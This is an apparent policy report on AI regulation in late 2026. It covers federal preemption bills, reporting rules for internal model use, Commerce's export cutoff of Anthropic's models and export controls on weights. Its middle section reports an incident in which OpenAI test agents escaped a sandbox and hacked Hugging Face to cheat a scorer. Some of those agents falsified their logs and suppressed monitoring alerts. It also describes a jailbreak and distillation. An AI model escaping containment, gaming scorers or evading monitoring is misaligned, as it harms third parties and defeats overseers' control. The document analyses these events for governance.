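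The bill's ban on state rules has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. A state requirement could therefore end before its federal replacement applied. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill overall, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

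Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, argued at a 1 December debate that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This concern is reasonable for state AI laws in general, but the frontier laws place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, although Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

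Opponents fear that Congress will entrench weak rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft turned a minimum standard for state legislation into a maximum. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed that draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws. The July text covers fewer subjects, but its restrictions have no expiry date.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that replaces the ban with floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more. If the federal deadline for incident reports stayed at 72 hours, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still set a deadline of 48 hours.

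The comparison is harder when a law is stricter in some ways and weaker in others. California gives developers longer to report incidents, for example, but protects whistleblowers, which the July bill does not. A court could compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision, and the second approach would preserve more state rules. The final wording will need to specify which approach applies and who decides.

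The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

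### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The bill would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

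The draft is based on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts, the framework applies to developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million from AI or budget more than $1 billion for AI research each year. A laboratory with a large research budget but no sales could therefore be covered, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave it in the lowest tier.

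Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that Anthropic's draft requires the government to convince a judge before it can stop anything, while the Act lets the Secretary act first and a court may review the final order later. Requiring a judge's approval first better protects developers against a mistaken or political decision, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in such protection after the June suspension. But it could delay action in an emergency. The delay might be short if the evidence were ready,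 because American judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours.

Baker Botts describes no separate rule for open-weight models. A judge could presumably forbid a developer from publishing weights, but the order would have to come before publication. For a model on K3's schedule, Commerce would have eleven days after the hosted launch to test it, gather evidence and go to court.

### The bills after the midterm elections

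Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before the new one meets in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

The bill went to two House committees in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, so she may now go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human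 involvement.

Other members of Congress want to go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. A developer can shut down a hosted model but not downloaded copies of its weights, so Lieu's bill could, depending on its final wording, prevent covered companies from publishing weights at all.

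Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, will join the House in January and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. But President Trump can veto any bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have. They would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Trahan's outline could make both harder to get because it would leave states free to add stricter rules (floor preemption), while the White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

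## Reaching models used inside the developer before release

Most duties on developers start when they offer a model to somebody else. California's model report is due when a third party gets access, and the EU's main assessment comes before a model goes on the market. But a developer's staff can use a model for months before then, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and the company may never release it.

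Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect this gap to grow as developers use their best models to speed up their own research. The most capable models will then usually be available only to their developers. In July 2026, copies of one such model broke into another company's systems during a test at OpenAI.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

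To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, in an isolated test environment. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

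Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

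Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and a day later the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down and made repairs. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

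### The legal duties in July

Of the three main state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force. Nobody had died or been injured, so OpenAI had to report the attack only if it fell into the law's category for models that deceive their developer. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

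That conclusion is open to question. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and KQED describes this exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion probably did not apply.

Arnold and Llerena noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. After the hearing, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched how to falsify their own activity logs, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. The category also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to prove from an attack that did limited damage, though hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody ordered is at least some evidence of that risk.

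A report might not have given the state much information anyway. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and the versions that legislators receive may leave out trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The emergency office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

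Other laws were a poor fit. California's data-breach law puts the duty to disclose on the hacked company. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access.

### Rules that cover internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send the emergency office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, according to a California Legislature analysis. Their published safety frameworks must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

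OpenAI would have had to send the state a summary only if it had assessed its research model for catastrophic risk. On a calendar-quarter schedule, a summary of an assessment made in early July could have arrived at the end of September, more than two months after the attack. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring developers to report their assessments, without setting minimum requirements for those assessments, gives them a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

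The framework may have been more useful to the state. If OpenAI had promised in it to stop a test after a certain kind of warning and had not done so, the attorney general could seek a penalty. His case would be much weaker if the promise were vaguer.

In the EU, a developer may have to notify the Commission of a planned model well before release. Under the Code of Practice, it must also assess the model's risks and protect its weights before putting it on the market. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act did not apply to a research model it never meant to sell.

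The Commission had a better claim over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the report was due by 25 July. But it is unsettled whether a test copy with reduced safeguards counts as the model on the market. The Commission also had no power to fine model providers until 2 August.

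As now written, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have been the most useful of these rules had it been in force. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting a loss of control, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 23 July. But an official could argue that OpenAI had enough facts on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken over an internal service. That would have made the deadline 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The bill's emergency power also covers internal use, so the Commerce Department could have ordered the tests to stop if it had found an imminent catastrophic risk.

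The disclosure and audit rules in Representative Lori Trahan's reworked version might not have applied in July, when OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. According to Lau and colleagues, the rules concern recursive self-improvement, meaning AI development done largely by AI. OpenAI has not said whether the research model also helped to build other models. A rule limited to AI-driven development would not cover a dangerous test, so the wider incident reporting that Trahan also plans may matter more here.

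### What the official inquiries can compel

Most officials had to start with what OpenAI and its invited researchers chose to publish. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information. The researchers say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's response to the attack, so they could not establish whether managers should have stopped the tests sooner.

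The table shows the main American inquiries and the legal force behind them.

| Body | Main step by December 2026 | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Subpoena, then a lawsuit | Evidence from OpenAI; changes to its testing and penalties if the court agrees |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Documents and sworn testimony; it can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
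| Senate subcommittee on disaster management | Letter with 16 questions | Nothing by letter; a committee subpoena would be binding |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Statement that companies must report and fix incidents | No penalty announced |

The FTC's demands each run to more than 50 pages and cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. The answers could reveal far more about internal testing than a report under SB 53 would. But the FTC's power covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and the victim in July was another company. A case that OpenAI misled its customers about its precautions would fit that power better than a case about the test itself.

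Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI for answers and documents by 1 October. He complained that the outside researchers could not question the research model, which was involved in 95 per cent of the agents' attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. It is unclear how fully OpenAI answered. House members had earlier asked for incident logs by 24 August and received only some a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Democrats have promised more subpoenas when they take control of Congress in January.

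The White House task force calls incident reporting a national security duty, and its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering making reporting mandatory. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the task force has not explained how it would check compliance or punish companies that don't report. The task force has until about 1 February, 120 days from 4 October, to make recommendations.

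Foreign governments have an interest too. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI's models also gained access to Australian and Canadian government systems. An Australian parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and demand documents within Australia, but it cannot readily force executives in San Francisco to attend a hearing. It can question OpenAI publicly, and the company has a commercial reason to answer if it wants Australian government customers.

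Even an authority with a subpoena has to wait for the company to work out what its agents did, and few regulators could repeat that work themselves. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was searching about 50 petabytes of training and test data. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the search costs over $500,000 a day and could take months.

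### Pauses by the companies

OpenAI could act much faster than any of these authorities. It stopped the hacking test within a day of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, although it found and stopped another version six days later. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model itself. California did not sue until November, and a court has yet to decide whether OpenAI must change how it tests models.

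A company that pauses its tests also decides when to resume them. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July because its own staff considered the repairs sufficient, and it didn't need an outsider's approval. An independent reviewer might also have wrongly judged the repairs sufficient, but could have asked why agents had been exchanging messages since May.

OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The company says its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This only works if the monitoring stays on, though. The Associated Press reports that California, in its lawsuit, cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

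Pauses can also be expensive, and rivals may keep working. Companies sometimes pause despite this commercial pressure, as OpenAI did when it delayed a new model in late September over safety concerns. But the Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies on safety, found this summer that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if a model approached certain danger levels, according to KQED. A company can change such a promise much more easily than it can ignore a court order. Voluntary pauses are useful in the first hours of an emergency, but they are a poor substitute for a legal power to keep a model switched off.

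### Open-weight and foreign developers

An open-weight developer has the same private period before release. Before Moonshot offered K3 to customers, an early version was already doing much of the team's technical work, and outsiders could not see how staff used the model. Once the weights are published, outsiders can test them for dangerous behaviour, but they still cannot see the company's logs, the versions it discarded or the warnings its staff dismissed. Wijk and colleagues needed about 1,300 transcripts from inside OpenAI to reconstruct the agents' reasoning.

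Missing an incident at this stage can do more harm if the developer then publishes the weights. OpenAI was able to lock away the model that led the attack because it held every copy. A developer that published a model with similar tendencies before anyone understood them could not take it back. A rule for open-weight developers would therefore need to require incident reports during training and testing, while the developer can still decide not to publish.

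When the developer is abroad, an authority may not learn that an incident has happened. KQED pointed out in July that Chinese developers' silence did not mean their models had never escaped. The July attack came to light because a victim noticed it and the developer connected it to its own test. An escape that stayed inside a company's network would have no outside victim to report it.

American and European authorities would also struggle to claim jurisdiction before Moonshot offers a model abroad, because until then it has no foreign customers for that model and has not placed it on the EU market. SB 53's duty on internal use would probably not apply to K3 in any case, because the model seems to fall below the compute threshold. Authorities in Beijing are much better placed to inspect Moonshot before release, and foreign governments would depend on them to share what they found.

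## Cutting off access to a hosted model

A government can cut off customers' access to a hosted model already on sale by issuing an order to its developer. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using either model without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Fable 5 was available again within three weeks. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

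### The order and its reversal

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

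Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours and left its older models running. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Press accounts of the government's reasons differ. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, says the government feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts could be right if he named the risk the law required him to name but offered no evidence for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also complained that it had received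 no specific details.

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the researchers had only got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It repeated the exercise with eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same code.

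Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an incentive to play the problem down. But it also says that testers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the repair. The government has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to both Anthropic's and those organisations' foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. A third letter, dated 30 June, lifted the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

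Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. In his second letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

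### Whether access to a model is an export

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Usually a company checks the published rules for whether its product, customer or destination requires a licence. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company privately, without prior public consultation, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, though it had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

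Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a regulation on military intelligence that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion. The text BIS posted limits that risk to China, Russia, four other named countries and two country groups. It is hard to see how this justifies requiring a licence for a customer in Canada, unless Commerce believes that anyone abroad might pass the model on. BIS reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement works much like a ban.

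Both grounds apply only to an export, a re-export or a transfer. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Such a release is called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

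If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens Fable 5's weights at Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and the weights are controlled technology, Anthropic has probably made a deemed export to India. When a customer in Toronto types a question and receives an answer, text crosses the border, but the weights stay on the server, and the customer never sees them or the model's source code.

BIS has long treated remote use of this kind as outside its rules. In 2009, it concluded that a company selling computing power over the internet was not sending the user any technology, according to BSA (2023), a software industry group. In 2014, it took the same view of customers who use controlled software in the cloud without downloading it (DeButts, 2014). It added in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology itself (Harvard Law Review's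 *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). In January 2026, the House of Representatives, evidently seeing a gap in the law, passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. The bill was still pending when Anthropic got its models back.

### How the government could defend the order

Commerce could argue that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Software for conducting cyberattacks can be such an item, so an answer explaining how to build it might be controlled technology, and Anthropic releases its answers to users. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. It would also explain why a jailbreak worried Commerce, since the filters keep such answers from reaching foreigners. But under this theory a request to translate a recipe would not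 need a licence, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

A second defence relies on distillation, which can transfer part of a model's ability without the weights leaving the server. Commerce could argue that if access lets a rival copy the model, giving access amounts to releasing it. The order came amid a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

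The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not turn object code into a release, the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat into one. The comparison is persuasive for a customer who asks a few questions, but less so for an organised campaign that sends millions to copy the model.

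Commerce can also point out that its 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned computing power and conventional software, neither of which could give a stranger expert help with an attack. This is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker reason to suddenly reinterpret the existing text. The order probably had a strong legal basis for employees who handle the weights, but a weak one for almost everyone else it affected.

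On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports that the company dropped the case once access returned and mentions no ruling. Commerce could therefore send the same kind of letter to another company, which would have no precedent to cite.

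### A fast tool that hit the wrong people

Lutnick needed to reach only Anthropic. Its customers and the cloud companies that resell its models did not have to cooperate or know about the order in advance. No other enforcement point gives a government so much control so quickly over a model already on sale. The European Commission would request information and possibly evaluate the model before ordering a withdrawal, and the draft bills in Congress would at least require findings by an official or a judge.

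The quick cutoff also took Fable 5 away from American users, whose access Commerce had not restricted, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Companies that defend networks lost Mythos 5, the version made for them. More than a hundred executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, and the company may have needed some of them to repair the safeguard.

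*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, since it made the order's burden visible to every customer. But with criminal penalties at stake on a Friday evening, a cautious lawyer would probably have advised a total shutdown anyway.

Customers abroad learned that an American official could remove a product they depended on. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai responded to the order by releasing an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day and promoting it as free of borders. Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight, so the order at most affected the release's timing and advertising, but it gave Z.ai a strong sales argument.

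### Finer tools and what they need

**Identity checks** would let a developer exclude some people and keep serving the rest. The developer can check location fairly easily from a user's internet address and payment details. Nationality is much harder to check. The developer would have to admit an American in Berlin and exclude a Russian in Boston, so each user would have to show documents.

Business customers make this harder. If a software firm in Seattle builds Fable 5 into its helpdesk, Anthropic sees requests from the firm's account and cannot tell that a contractor in Brazil typed one of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies would have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that passes requests to a restricted model. The developer would have to rely on its customers to check their own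 users, and it would need contracts that require this and audits to catch customers that did not comply. Such a system would take months to build, so a government that wants to use it in an emergency has to ask for it beforehand.

**Tiers of access** avoid most of this work by vetting organisations. Under Lutnick's second letter, Anthropic only had to check that a customer was on the list, and the customer's foreign employees could then use Mythos 5 too. The company has kept the arrangement for later models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

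Someone still has to decide who belongs in the upper tier. In June, Lutnick made that decision and kept the right to change the list at any time. A fairer system would publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. It would also need to monitor approved partners for stolen passwords and resold access, since an attacker who cannot qualify may look for a partner with poor security.

**Limits on particular capabilities** block dangerous requests without cutting off anyone's access. They depend on classifiers that can distinguish an attacker from a programmer fixing a bug, and even a good classifier makes many mistakes when attacks are rare.

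**Hypothetical example.** Users send a million coding requests, of which 100 are part of an attack. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else:

0.99 × 100 = 99 attacks blocked

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 harmless requests blocked

The filter turns away about a hundred honest users for every attacker it stops, and one attack still gets through. The developer can make the filter stricter or looser, but cannot remove the trade-off between blocking honest users and missing attacks without a better classifier.

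Governments also need a way to decide when a jailbreak justifies intervention. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that scores each one on four points:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

On Anthropic's account, the method in Amazon's report would score close to zero on the first point. Hoefer explains that officials might not accept this because they cannot take a capability back once it has spread, so they may consider it dangerous even if other models already have it. The scale reflects Anthropic's side of this argument, so a government should be slow to adopt it unchanged. Still, either approach would be better than none, because a developer could then predict which findings would lead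 a government to cut off access to its product.

Mayer Brown also suggests a more precise legal tool. BIS could place models with defined technical features in a holding category of its control list, so all developers would know where the threshold was. This would replace the secret letter with a public rule, but it would not settle whether remote access is an export.

### How capability leaks from a hosted model

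A developer can cut off a customer's access to a hosted model but cannot recover the answers the model has already given. To distil a model, a rival collects its answers to a large set of questions in the areas the rival cares about, often with the model's reasoning or working code, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model lacks the original's filters, and a later order to shut off the hosted model does not affect it.

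In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and said the developers had used services that resell access.

The figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar questions. The records Anthropic keeps of Fable 5 help with this. Passing suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 also limits what a rival can learn from Fable 5, but the rival can still learn from Opus.

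Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attribution without its logs. Critics also objected that AI companies, including Anthropic, had trained their own models on other people's writing without permission, and questioned how much the three developers had gained from Claude. If each of Moonshot's exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 3.4 billion, or about 0.02 per cent of the text used to pre-train Kimi K2. A small amount of well-chosen material can improve a model considerably in the later stages of training, so this comparison understates the value of Claude's answers. Anthropic made the accusation five months before Kimi K3 was released, and it does not establish whether K3 learned anything from Claude.

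Theft of the weights is a more complete loss, because the thief gets the whole model and can use it outside the developer's classifiers and logs. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a hosted model of K3's size, 1.56 terabytes, in about three and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers to 10 megabits per second, copying it would take about two weeks, leaving far more time to notice the theft. Such limits and strict control over which employees can reach the weights do more to keep a hosted model controllable than any power to shut it down later.

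### Why the letter would not have worked on Kimi K3

Commerce could send Moonshot an identical letter, but a company in Beijing has no obvious reason to obey it. Even if Moonshot obeyed, it could close only its own service, and other hosts and downloaded copies would be unaffected. The letter would also conflict with the regulations posted by BIS, which generally exclude software that anyone can obtain from a public website.

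Commerce could instead write individually to American companies that host K3. That might remove the most convenient ways to use it in the United States, but hosts elsewhere would continue to offer it. To have the same effect as the June letter, an order would have had to reach Moonshot during the eleven days when K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service, and only China's government could have issued one.

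## Restricting the publication and export of weights

Authorities can stop an open-weight release only before the developer publishes the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after publication the developer has lost control of the weights and export rules can work only at other points. No American law in force requires developers to get permission before publishing weights, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to block publication is still a proposal.

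Export law has not filled the gap, even though a public download sends the weights abroad. The Commerce Department has written only one control specifically on weights, and that control exempted published ones.

### Category 4E091

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited where companies could send advanced chips. It also added a category for model weights, numbered 4E091, to the Commerce Department's control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the category's target as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

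Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the category covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Sending the weights to any other country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for countries outside a favoured list. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had trained on certain chips subject to American export law. BIS believed that no model yet met the test.

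The category left out:

- published weights;
- closed models built on published ones, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher;
- closed models trained with less compute than the largest published model.

If the largest open-weight model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no export licence, even though that is twice the category's threshold. A closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 would need one until somebody published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26.

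This moving threshold makes sense if the aim is to deny rivals something they cannot already download. It does little against misuse, because the control loosens as powerful models spread. Oddly, the exclusion of published weights also meant that a developer needed a licence to send a covered model privately to a partner in India, but the category no longer applied if the developer published the weights worldwide, including to China.

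Politics may partly explain the exclusion. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* cites the backlash against SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered open models.

BIS never enforced Category 4E091. Companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS formally repealed it only on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule on remote access to chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS also deleted its definition of model weights and the provision on weights trained abroad (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The category was therefore still on the list in June 2026,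 when Commerce cut off Fable 5, but Commerce used other powers to do so.

### Why export law leaves published material alone

Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, software and technology count as published once the public can obtain them without restrictions on sharing them further, for example from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The export regulations generally do not cover published material. Requiring a license to export a file achieves little if people in every country can already download it, and scientists would struggle to publish if they had to check each reader's nationality.

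Most open-weight models probably fit this definition, although Mondaq notes that this can depend on the licence. K3's licence limits how large hosts may use the files more than it limits copying, so K3 probably counts as published too.

Commerce makes exceptions for some published encryption software and for files ready to produce a gun on a 3D printer, both of which it still controls. For encryption, the regulations treat posting the software on an open website as a possible export. Commerce could write a similar exception for the weights of the most capable models, but it has not.

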